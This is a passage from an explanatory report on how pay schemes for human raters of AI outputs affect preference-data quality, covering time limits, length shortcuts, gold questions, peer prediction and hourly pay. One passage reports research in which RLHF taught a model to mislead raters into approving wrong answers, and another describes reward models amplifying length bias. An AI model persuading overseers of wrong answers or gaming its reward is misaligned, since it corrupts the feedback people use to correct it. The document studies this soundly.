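A rater can choose one answer over another after reading both in full, or after reading only the first paragraph of each. Lambert mentions "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Raters who stop reading early would produce this bias, although a good opening can also sway people who read everything. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes The Guardian's account of a rater on Google's Gemini models whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 for a task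 that involved reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words per response.

Checking facts takes time that may not be counted as work. In Glassdoor's *Pitiful pay and lack of tasks* (2025), an anonymous worker for the platform Outlier complains that the tasks required checking answers against other web pages, but that the time spent on those pages, about half the work, did not count. This is one unverified review, but it shows how a timer that runs only inside the rating software could make fact-checking unpaid.

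Raters also need time to recognise when a fluent answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct. Training on human preferences made the system more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on a question-answering task and 18.3 percent on a programming task. The study didn't compare different time limits, so it doesn't show how much extra time would have helped. But it suggests that hurried raters may face harder judgements as training continues, because the system gets better at persuading them.

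A rater who can't tell which answer is better can help the company by saying so. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, let raters answer "no preference", and they did so in 20 percent of cases. Some companies force a choice by using scales with no middle point. Raters can also report doubt by passing a task to someone better qualified, but they lose money by doing so if they are paid only for completed judgements. Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialised material they didn't understand. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand.

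Asking about unclear instructions also takes time that per-judgement pay doesn't cover, and the questions may go unanswered. A rater who spoke to Bianet said that team leaders rarely replied to questions about changing guidelines, and that some had posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. Leaving raters unsure of the rules could hurt the company, since detailed rules improved accuracy much more than a bonus did in the wheelchair-access experiment.

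### How companies pay raters

AI companies often hire raters through a vendor, and the vendor may be paid on a different basis from the rater. The vendor micro1 says that most vendors and clients agree on a flat rate per task. The rater may still earn an hourly wage, in which case the vendor, rather than the rater, profits from speed. If a vendor charges $3 per judgement and pays raters $15 an hour, it keeps $1.50 after wages on a six-minute judgement and $2.50 on a two-minute one.

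Some platforms pay raters per task. Mindrift pays for completed and approved tasks at a rate shown in the task description. Others advertise hourly rates. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* offers up to $15 an hour for general work, plus temporary "surge" bonuses that add 7.5 percent on average. Rates for specialists vary widely. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to research by Julián Posada reported by Infobae.

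Many hourly jobs also have a time limit for each task. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour, and 69 percent had to meet "average estimated times". More than half of that 69 percent said the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

Pay for raters who exceed a task's time limit varies. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to review a video that could be three hours long, with no pay for extra time. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects a task expired after an hour, and the rater then lost the whole hour's pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a trainer who earned a reduced rate for extra time. A rater in Bianet's report said the client had sharply cut the time for each task and that pay was withheld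 for overruns.

These accounts show that such limits exist, but not how common they are. A union helped run the survey and recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents included writers and content moderators as well as raters.

Platforms' terms and recent lawsuits suggest that an advertised hourly rate can overstate what raters earn. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms allow it to delay or suspend payments during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses in *McKinney v. Scale AI*, but denied breaking the law. By 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. In *White v. Mercor*, workers accuse Mercor of misclassifying experts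 as contractors and deducting hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration. Neither case is about whether pay affected the quality of ratings.

Vendors disagree about the best form of pay, and all of them have a financial interest in the answer. Mercor, which earns a percentage of what raters earn, recommends hourly pay and warns that per-task pay encourages shortcuts and leads raters to choose the easiest tasks. micro1, which bills its clients by the hour, gives similar advice. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, from the vendor Pareto, argues that expert workers prefer pay per task because they are fast, and that the quality of their work stays high.

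### The gain from hurrying

Suppose a rater earns $1.50 per judgement. A rater who spends six careful minutes on each one makes ten judgements an hour and earns $15, while one who spends two hurried minutes makes 30 and earns $45. The table compares this with three kinds of hourly pay, assuming another task is always waiting.

| Pay plan | 2 minutes each | 6 minutes each | 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
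| $1.50 per judgement | $45 | $15 | $7.50 |
| $15 an hour, no limit | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $15 an hour, at most 6 paid minutes per judgement | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| $15 an hour, nothing for a judgement that takes over 6 minutes | $15 | $15 | $0 |

A time limit acts like a piece rate for anyone who needs longer than the limit, and a limit that cancels all pay for the task when a rater exceeds it is harsher. But neither limit rewards a rater for finishing early. A vendor that pays for the full six minutes however quickly the rater finishes in effect pays a piece rate. Raters may also hurry if they think the slowest will lose their jobs. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the person in charge of Google's rating projects had warned people at a meeting to get their times down or lose the work.

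Six minutes is a reasonable figure for comparing long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a simple choice between two long responses to a difficult query took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. At a fixed price per pair, the quickest of those would pay 30 times as much per hour as the slowest, so a rater who can skip tasks has good reason to skip the long ones.

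The threat of a penalty could offset the gain from hurrying. In the example, the hurried rater makes 30 judgements an hour and earns an extra $30, so the expected penalty would have to be $1 per judgement. If the only penalty is losing the $1.50 payment, the company would have to catch and reject two-thirds of hurried judgements. If dismissal would cost the rater $1,000 in future earnings, a one in 1,000 chance of dismissal per hurried judgement would be enough. The threat works only if raters think that carelessness makes dismissal more likely. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31 percent had been suspended, but 86 percent said that the standards for remaining in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.

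### Random errors and shared shortcuts

The harm from hurried judgements depends on how raters make them. Suppose that 80 percent of careful raters prefer answer A and that B is longer. Now suppose that 40 percent of judgements come from people who don't compare the answers properly. If they choose at random, half of them still make the choice they would have made carefully, so only 20 percent of all choices flip. If they all choose the longer answer, the result is quite different:

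with random choices: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

with the longer answer: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

| Judgements | Share choosing A | A's score minus B's | Chance that most of 5 raters choose A | Chance that most of 101 raters choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | +1.39 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 40% at random | 68% | +0.75 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 40% for the longer answer | 48% | −0.08 | 46% | 34% |

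Random choices weaken the measured preference for A without reversing it, so the company can still detect it by collecting more judgements. Because the shortcut reverses the preference, more judgements only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

In this example, the preference reverses once raters make more than 37.5 percent of choices by simply picking the longer answer. If careful raters were split 60 to 40 in favour of A, about 17 percent would be enough. Shortcuts therefore most easily reverse close comparisons, which also need the most care.

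The same shortcut exaggerates the preference for A in pairs where A is longer. There, A gets 48 percent from careful raters and another 40 percent from the rest, which makes 88 percent and a score gap of 1.99. If half of the pairs are of each kind, the reward model can separate the two influences:

value of being better = (1.99 − 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.96

value of being longer = (1.99 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 1.04

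It would reward length slightly more than quality, even though most raters were careful. An AI system can usually lengthen an answer more easily than improve it, so further training may favour length even more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research by Eisenstein and colleagues in which training greatly amplified a slight length bias in the data. It also cites work by Bu and colleagues in which correcting for length made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall.

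### What measurements of raters show

Raters often disagree even without per-judgement pay. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to rate pairs of answers. Two people judged each of 720 pairs, and they gave the same response 59 percent of the time, compared with about 36 percent expected by chance given how often people chose A, B or neither. Not all of the disagreement was error, because the instructions were deliberately general and let the students define quality as they wished.

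Differences in taste are a less plausible explanation when raters contradict their own earlier judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two existing sets of ratings. In one set, a person had scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, a user says hello and the AI system offers to help. In the other set, people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases.

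These errors were not evenly balanced. More inconsistent people rated requests as about 13 points less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The scale may explain some of this, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inattention probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the most inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

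The best evidence on length comes from lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to compare them. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. Better documents were nearly always longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. These twelve had chosen the better document in 70.3 percent of the original pairs, but only 43.7 percent of the altered ones.

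This result gives a rough check on the assumption that 40 percent of choices go to the longer answer. If a fixed share of choices went to the longer document because of its length, that share would equal the drop between the two rounds, about 27 percent. The margin of error runs from 11 to 41 percent, so the assumed 40 percent is near the top of the range. The true share could be lower than this calculation suggests, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, which would have given some lawyers good reason to change their minds.

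Studies of other preference data find weaker or less consistent effects. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only slightly longer on average. *Cheems* (2025), which built Chinese reward models, found that people favoured moderately longer answers but tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference in length was very large. On medical questions, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people preferred longer answers even when those answers were no safer.

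None of this shows that per-judgement pay causes the shortcut. Yang and colleagues did not vary pay, and 11 of their lawyers worked for free. The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison but took a median of 1.92 minutes, although they had often read one or both documents in an earlier comparison. They favoured the better document in 70.8 percent of the slower half of judgements, compared with 64.9 percent of the faster half. That is consistent with haste reducing accuracy, but the documents they judged quickly may have differed from the others.

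### When raters use AI tools

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. If that takes 30 seconds, a rater paid $1.50 per judgement could earn $180 an hour.

Nobody seems to know how many raters use AI to make their judgements. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers to write text, and 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Most of them recognised the writing style, and nine had workers who said they had used AI. The figure counts researchers rather than workers, so it doesn't show what share of responses came from AI. AI use would be much harder to notice among raters, because a choice between A and B has no writing style. The vendors that collected ratings for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took measures to prevent it.

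A chatbot may check facts better than a hurried rater, but if many raters consult similar chatbots, the company will get fewer independent opinions, and the judgements will look more reliable because they match. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI models tended to agree with each other more than people did. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that AI judges also favour long answers, so consulting them might reinforce the shortcut of judging by length. In Yang and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the better legal document 59.9 percent of the time, 7 percentage points less often than the lawyers. Newer models may do better, but a company that wants a model's opinion can get it directly for much less than it pays raters.

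### Which findings carry over to raters

Raters paid per judgement work under mostly the same conditions as those in which quality fell in the Chinese factories. Software counts their output exactly, careful work takes longer, and a manager usually can't tell whether a particular judgement is right. Raters may also gain more from hurrying. The factory bonus averaged about 40 percent of base pay, while the hurried rater in the example earns three times as much as the careful one.

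However, a crooked label spoils only one box, while a preference for long answers shared among raters can affect everything the AI system later writes. A company can test whether a batch of ratings improves its system, and Lambert describes buyers discarding poor batches, but this doesn't identify which rater was careless.

The factory workers always had another box to pack, but raters often run out of tasks. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66 percent spent at least three hours a week waiting for work. A rater with a fixed allocation of tasks has less incentive to hurry, because finishing early doesn't let them earn more unless they have other paid work to go to. When raters share a pool of tasks, scarcity strengthens the incentive to hurry. The rater who spoke to Bianet said her project's workforce had tripled and that new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her work fell from 20 hours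 a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

Raters' concern for their reputation is also hard to predict from the earlier experiments. The median respondent in the union survey had been with their employer for a year, much longer than the letter packers, but many raters apparently still don't know what could get them suspended. Some may take care because they are afraid, and others may decide that it makes no difference. Some also care about the people who will read the answers. One rater quoted by Futurism imagined someone sitting in a car, looking up the bladder cancer they had just been diagnosed with.

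The positive spillover from performance pay for Indian teachers probably has no close equivalent in the rating of AI outputs. Better reading skills helped the teachers' pupils in science, but finishing one judgement quickly does little to make a rater more careful with the next. Practice might eventually make raters both faster and more accurate, as Pareto claims it does for experts.

No known randomised experiment compares per-judgement and hourly pay for people who rate AI outputs. The closest is the Planet Hunters experiment, where workers paid per graph hurried and found fewer of the dips than workers paid per minute. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 people to choose between AI answers, but it studied bonuses and checks rather than these two forms of pay. Comparing existing per-judgement and hourly projects wouldn't isolate the effect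 of pay, because their tasks and raters may also differ.

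## Which payment schemes protect the quality of ratings?

A company can protect the quality of ratings by paying in a way that makes hurrying pointless. It can also measure some of the care that a count of judgements leaves out, and pay for that as well. The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What the company newly measures | What it still doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time spent | What the rater did with the time |
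| Per-judgement pay with gold questions | Accuracy on items with known answers | Care on close comparisons |
| Bonus for agreeing with other raters | How well a rater's choices match other people's | Whether the shared choice is right |
| Reviewer scores | A reviewer's opinion of some judgements | The other judgements, and the reviewer's own care |
| Mixtures | Several of these | Anything that every part of the mixture misses |

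A gold question is a rating task with a known answer, mixed in with the others to check the rater.

### Why single checks are weak

Suppose that hurrying saves a rater four minutes per judgement, which is worth $1 at $15 an hour. The company checks 5 percent of judgements and fines the rater for each one that fails. Careful raters fail 20 percent of checks, because sensible people disagree about many answers, and hurried raters fail 30 percent. Hurrying on one judgement then raises the expected fine by

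0.05 × (0.30 − 0.20) × fine = 0.005 × fine

To outweigh the $1 a rater saves by being careless, the fine would have to be more than $200, for a judgement that pays $1.50. Careful raters would sometimes have to pay it too. At $200, their fines would average 0.05 × 0.20 × $200 = $2 per judgement, which is more than they earn.

Checking every judgement would reduce the necessary fine to $10, but someone would then have to know the right answer for each one. The underlying problem is that a single failure is weak evidence of haste, since a hurried rater is only 1.5 times as likely to fail as a careful one.

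Many checks together are much better evidence. Suppose the company fails any rater who gets more than a quarter of the checked items wrong:

| Checked items | Chance that a careful rater fails | Chance that a hurried rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 20 | 20% | 58% |
| 100 | 9% | 84% |
| 400 | under 1% | 98% |

A rater who makes 2,000 judgements will have about 100 checked. Hurrying throughout saves $2,000 worth of time but cuts the chance of passing the check from 91 to 16 percent. To make hurrying unprofitable, a bonus for passing would have to exceed about $2,670, or $1.33 per judgement. A careful rater could still average $3,000 in total, the same as at $1.50 per judgement, if the company moved most of the pay into the bonus.

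But raters can also hurry on just some of their judgements. With a bonus of $2,700, a rater would do best to hurry on about a fifth of judgements. That saves $400 and lowers the chance of the bonus by about 11 percentage points, which costs the rater about $300 on average.

The company can prevent this by basing pay on the number of failed checks instead of a pass mark. It could start from $7,000 and deduct slightly more than $200 for each failed check. A careful rater would fail about 20 checks and earn about $3,000, and hurrying any judgement would cost the rater more than it saved. The deduction is as large as the original fine, but higher fixed pay offsets it and luck partly averages out over the 100 checks. A careful rater's pay would still typically vary by about $800 either way. If the company checked 400 judgements instead of 100, the deduction could fall to about $50 and the typical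 variation to $400.

### Modelling raters who choose how careful to be

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem in general terms. In their model, a rater chooses what share of items to judge carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company can't see that share, but it can check some items. The chance of passing each check is

(1 + c × share judged carefully) ÷ 2

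where c measures how informative the check is. Someone who always guesses passes half the time, whatever c is.

The company then offers either a base salary plus a bonus if the rater passes enough checks, or pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The model assumes that raters dislike risk, that extra care gets harder as they approach perfection, and that better ratings are worth more to the company, with diminishing returns. It also assumes that pay has upper and lower limits, and that the company knows enough about raters to predict how they will respond.

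Liu and colleagues compare both contracts with an ideal in which the company can see how careful the rater is. With n checked items, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to about 44 percent of its earlier size with the bonus and to 25 percent with steadily rising pay. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These results hold as the number of checks gets large, so they don't show which contract is better with only ten.

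The bonus improves more slowly because, as the test gets more accurate, raters need less of a safety margin above the pass mark and can take less care. The steadily rising contract has no pass mark to aim for, and its remaining cost comes from the luck in a rater's pay. If raters didn't mind risk and pay had no limits, a single check with a huge penalty and generous fixed pay would be enough.

Per-judgement pay mainly tempts raters to finish quickly and do more, but the model holds the number of judgements fixed, so it can include this temptation only as part of the cost of being careful.

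### Checking raters against experts or themselves

An expert can check a rater by judging the same items. But if 80 percent of careful people prefer answer A, a careful rater and a careful expert agree only 68 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent for a rater who guesses. Liu and colleagues estimate that a company would need to check 100 to 500 items to assess a rater reasonably well on three of the four sets of preference data they examined. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs of answers had a clear winner. Even these estimates are optimistic, because Liu and colleagues assume that the checker knows what share of people prefer each answer.

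For a rater who makes 1,000 judgements a week, a weekly assessment could therefore require an expert to repeat several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could instead hire the experts as raters, but would then need a way to assess them.

They suggest showing raters some items twice and checking whether they make the same choice. If careful raters repeat their choice 95 percent of the time, c is 0.9, compared with 0.36 for the expert check above. Under the model, one repeated item is then as informative as about 16 expert-checked items for a rater who is careful on 90 percent of items.

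This advantage depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent and pass every time. Repeated items can catch guessing but not the shared shortcuts that do more damage to a reward model. Raters may also pass by remembering an item or keeping notes. Liu and colleagues tested their ideas with simulations and existing data, not by paying raters under different contracts.

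### Choosing gold questions

The second paper from much the same team, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studies a scheme in which the company estimates how careful a rater was from their answers to gold questions, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. Its assumptions about risk, effort and pay are similar. The role of luck in deciding who gets the bonus shrinks at the same slow rate, 1/√(n log n), because raters again adjust their care to the test.

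The result also holds for kinds of carelessness other than random guessing. In one version, a less careful rater responds more weakly to differences in quality. If a fully careful rater would choose A over B 80 percent of the time, a rater half as sensitive to those differences would do so 67 percent of the time.

The paper recommends using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, that have clear answers and look like ordinary items. Candidates can come from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, and experts can then review them. In six preference datasets, the reward model usually matched people's choices on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs about which it was most certain.

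These two requirements conflict when most ordinary pairs are close. A rater who hurries may still pass the clear cases, just as hurried Planet Hunters workers did worst on the hardest graphs. Using a reward model to choose the questions may also build the model's biases into them. If the model's highest-confidence pairs are those in which the better answer is also much longer, a rater can pass by choosing the longer answer. A company could guard against this by including pairs in which experts agree that the shorter answer is clearly better.

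The paper's experiment, run on the online platform Prolific, compared two kinds of gold question. Some were ordinary-looking pairs with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared people who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining items differed more when the gold questions looked ordinary. This suggests that ordinary-looking questions identify good raters better, but it doesn't show that paying for correct answers makes raters more careful.

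### Experiments with pay for accuracy

In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues also offered some workers a dollar on top of their 50 cents if they found 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes than those without a bonus, the same improvement as when the extra dollar was unconditional. But only about half earned the bonus, so average pay was 97 cents instead of $1.50. In the picture-matching task, workers who could earn a dollar for getting 80 percent right did better than workers who got the dollar regardless.

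Further proofreading trials varied the size of the bonus and what workers had to do to earn it. A bonus of 5 cents had little effect, and raising an already large bonus added little more. Requiring workers to find every mistake that others had found didn't clearly help, perhaps because some gave up. In one comparison, some workers had to find five mistakes and others had to find 25 percent of them. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two requirements were the same, but the workers given the percentage found 1.9 more. They didn't know the total, so they may have aimed high to be safe. A vague standard could therefore encourage care, but it would also leave careful raters unsure of their pay.

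Proofreading is easier to reward than rating because anyone can confirm a spelling mistake once somebody has pointed it out. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Christopher Harris in which workers judged the relevance of résumés, a task closer to rating. Bonuses for good performance improved the workers' judgements and led them to spend longer on the task.

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested fourteen social and financial incentive schemes on workers who analysed written or visual material. Mao and colleagues report that two schemes produced better work. Both made a worker's pay depend on other workers' answers, and one penalized disagreement. Rewards for accuracy did not clearly help, but Ho and colleagues note that these bonuses were only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents. With so many schemes, one or two might have appeared to work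 by chance.

A later experiment suggests that feedback matters as well as money. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. Some photographs had as many as 14 faces, and workers became less accurate as the number rose. The researchers tried five remedies:

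- paying more for photographs with more faces
- paying a bonus after the task
- splitting the task into smaller parts
- having workers improve on each other's boxes
- showing workers how accurate they had been on gold questions as they went along

Only the last of these improved quality. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards worked better than either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. The best version made the boxes 7.5 percent more accurate than they were with no visible gold questions.

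Feedback can teach workers what the company wants and remind them that it is checking their work. The temporary letter packers, by contrast, had to guess how closely anyone would check theirs. But feedback teaches only what the gold questions cover. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of examples can bias workers. A rater who sees only pairs in which the longer answer wins may wrongly learn that longer answers are better.

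### Paying raters to agree

When nobody knows the correct rating, a company could pay raters for matching one another. But raters can match more often by ignoring the quality of the answers. If careful raters split 80 to 20 between two answers, a random pair of them agrees 68 percent of the time, while raters who all pick the longer answer always agree.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward honest ratings when the company can only check raters' reports against each other. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an early version in which a rater who expects others to be honest earns the most by being honest too. But raters may earn even more if they all follow some dishonest strategy, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains. The paper adjusts the payments so that raters earn the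 most when they are all honest.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapt the idea to comparisons like those that train AI systems. Suppose there are three answers to a prompt. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. Rater 1's payment is then:

| Rater 1 picks | Earns a bonus if | Pays a penalty if |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rater 2 picks C over B | Rater 3 picks C over A |
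| B | Rater 2 picks B over C | Rater 3 picks A over C |

If rater 1 honestly prefers A to B, this suggests that A is strong and B is weak. Other people are therefore more likely to pick C over B than C over A, so rater 1 should expect more bonuses than penalties. If everyone picks whichever answer comes first in their pair, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

Suppose the three answers are equally likely to fall in any order of quality, and careful raters pick the better of two answers 80 percent of the time. If rater 1 picks A, rater 2 has a 56 percent chance of picking C and rater 3 has a 44 percent chance. With a bonus and penalty of $1 each, honest and careful work earns an average of 12 cents.

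A hurried rater who picks the better answer 70 percent of the time would earn 8 cents. The bonus and penalty would therefore each have to exceed $25 to outweigh the $1 saved by hurrying. These amounts are smaller than the $200 fine, but they apply to every judgement rather than one in twenty. As with gold questions, the company would need to add up results over many judgements so that pay did not depend mostly on luck.

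Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, honesty earns raters more than any other strategy they might all share, except for everyone reporting the opposite of what they think, which earns the same. The proof assumes that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. The company also has to collect comparisons among at least three answers, which could mean up to six times as many comparisons as it originally wanted.

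The proof doesn't cover raters who judge by some other feature they can all see. If everyone picks the longer answer, their choices always match, and in the same example they would earn an average of 33 cents, almost three times as much as careful raters. Peer prediction can discourage random guessing, but it could encourage raters to judge by a shared feature such as length, which is the most important shortcut to prevent.

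Chen and colleagues tested their rule on existing data on people's sushi preferences and on data from the music service Last.fm. They found that honest reports earned more than misreports, even though the data did not fit the rule's assumptions exactly. They did not test whether paying people this way makes them more honest or more careful.

### Penalizing raters who are right

Agreement bonuses can also penalize a rater who notices something that others miss. If four out of five raters like an answer that contains a subtle mistake, a rater who spots the mistake matches another rater 20 percent of the time by rating honestly and 80 percent of the time by going along with the majority. This matters when raters judge AI systems that have become good at persuading people of wrong answers.

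Defenders of peer prediction can reply that raters usually don't know they are in the minority, so they should treat their own opinion as a clue to what others will think. That reply is reasonable when raters are judging matters of taste, but less so when a doctor knows that most other raters will miss a dangerous dose.

Raters also lose less pay for occasional dissent when they are paid for average agreement over many items. A rater who takes an unpopular view on five items out of 100 would lose an average of three matches. Specialists may disagree with the majority much more often, so a company would do better to compare them with other specialists, or to have an expert settle disagreements before deciding on pay. But paying experts uses up much of the money that agreement bonuses save.

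### When raters recognize gold questions

Gold questions are expensive to create, so companies tend to reuse them, and raters can learn to recognize them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini designed a browser plug-in and a shared server that could let a group of workers pool information to identify likely gold questions. The system could still work when the questions were randomized in various ways or generated automatically.

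Checco and colleagues found that workers who used the system in an experiment spent more time on the questions it identified as gold but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. But people who rate for months under per-judgement pay may have more reason than these workers to save their effort for the gold questions.

A company can also choose which items to check after a rater has finished, so the rater cannot recognize them in advance. An expert then has to judge ordinary items, on which two careful people often disagree. It seems sensible to use gold questions to catch obvious carelessness and later checks to cover some of the harder comparisons.

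### Reviewers who are rushed too

A reviewer can check things that a gold question misses, such as whether a rater's written explanation mentions an error near the end of an answer. But careful reviewing takes time, and paying reviewers per item gives them the same reason to hurry that the raters have.

Reviewers who rush give less informative scores. If a careful reviewer would agree with a careful rater 68 percent of the time, a reviewer who picks at random on 40 percent of items would agree only 61 percent of the time. The company would then need almost three times as many reviewed items to distinguish the careful rater from one who guesses. A reviewer who favours long answers could do more harm, because raters would learn to favour long answers too.

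In the Pakistani schools, managers judged teachers more accurately after being required to visit classrooms more often, so giving reviewers more time may help. A company could also pay reviewers by the hour, test them with their own gold questions, and have a second person review some of the same items. Reviewers should make their own choice before they see the rater's, because otherwise they could approve it without checking. No known trial has tested these measures with reviewers of AI ratings.

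### What hourly pay costs

Hourly pay removes the financial gain from hurrying, but the company gets fewer judgements for its money. In the Planet Hunters experiment, workers paid per minute labelled an average of 46 graphs, compared with 61 for those paid per graph. Based on the reported averages, workers paid per graph would find about 27 percent more true dips for the same money, but they would label about 40 percent more graphs and miss more of the dips in each one.

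A company with an almost unlimited supply of items might accept that trade, unless hurried raters share a shortcut.

Spending longer on a judgement doesn't always improve it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open question whether giving raters more time helps once you account for the smaller amount of data this produces. It suggests that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, but hourly pay gives raters no financial reason to do so.

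Hettiachchi and colleagues note that vendors who charge clients by the hour may still set productivity quotas for their own staff. Like time limits, these quotas restore the pressure to hurry.

### Combining the schemes

Hourly pay and accuracy bonuses can complement each other. The original example used per-judgement pay, so the fine had to outweigh the $1 a rater gained by saving four minutes. With hourly pay and no quota, finishing early earns nothing, so the fine has to outweigh only the tedium of working carefully. If a rater would give up 10 cents to avoid that tedium, the necessary fine falls from $200 to $20. If the $20 were spread over many checks, it could become a modest bonus instead of most of a rater's income.

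A reasonable scheme might therefore combine hourly pay with regular feedback and a bonus that rises steadily with accuracy on a large set of gold questions. Repeated items could help identify raters who guess, and experts could review some close comparisons. The company would still need pairs that expose known shortcuts, such as choosing by length, because raters who use shortcuts can answer repeated items consistently. Each part has some theoretical or experimental support, but no known trial has tested the combination on people who rate AI outputs.

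Better records would make such a trial easier to learn from. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the data available to researchers typically contain only the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. If companies also recorded how long each judgement took, how the rater was paid and how long they had been working, researchers could check whether raters take shortcuts more often when their pay changes or they get tired.
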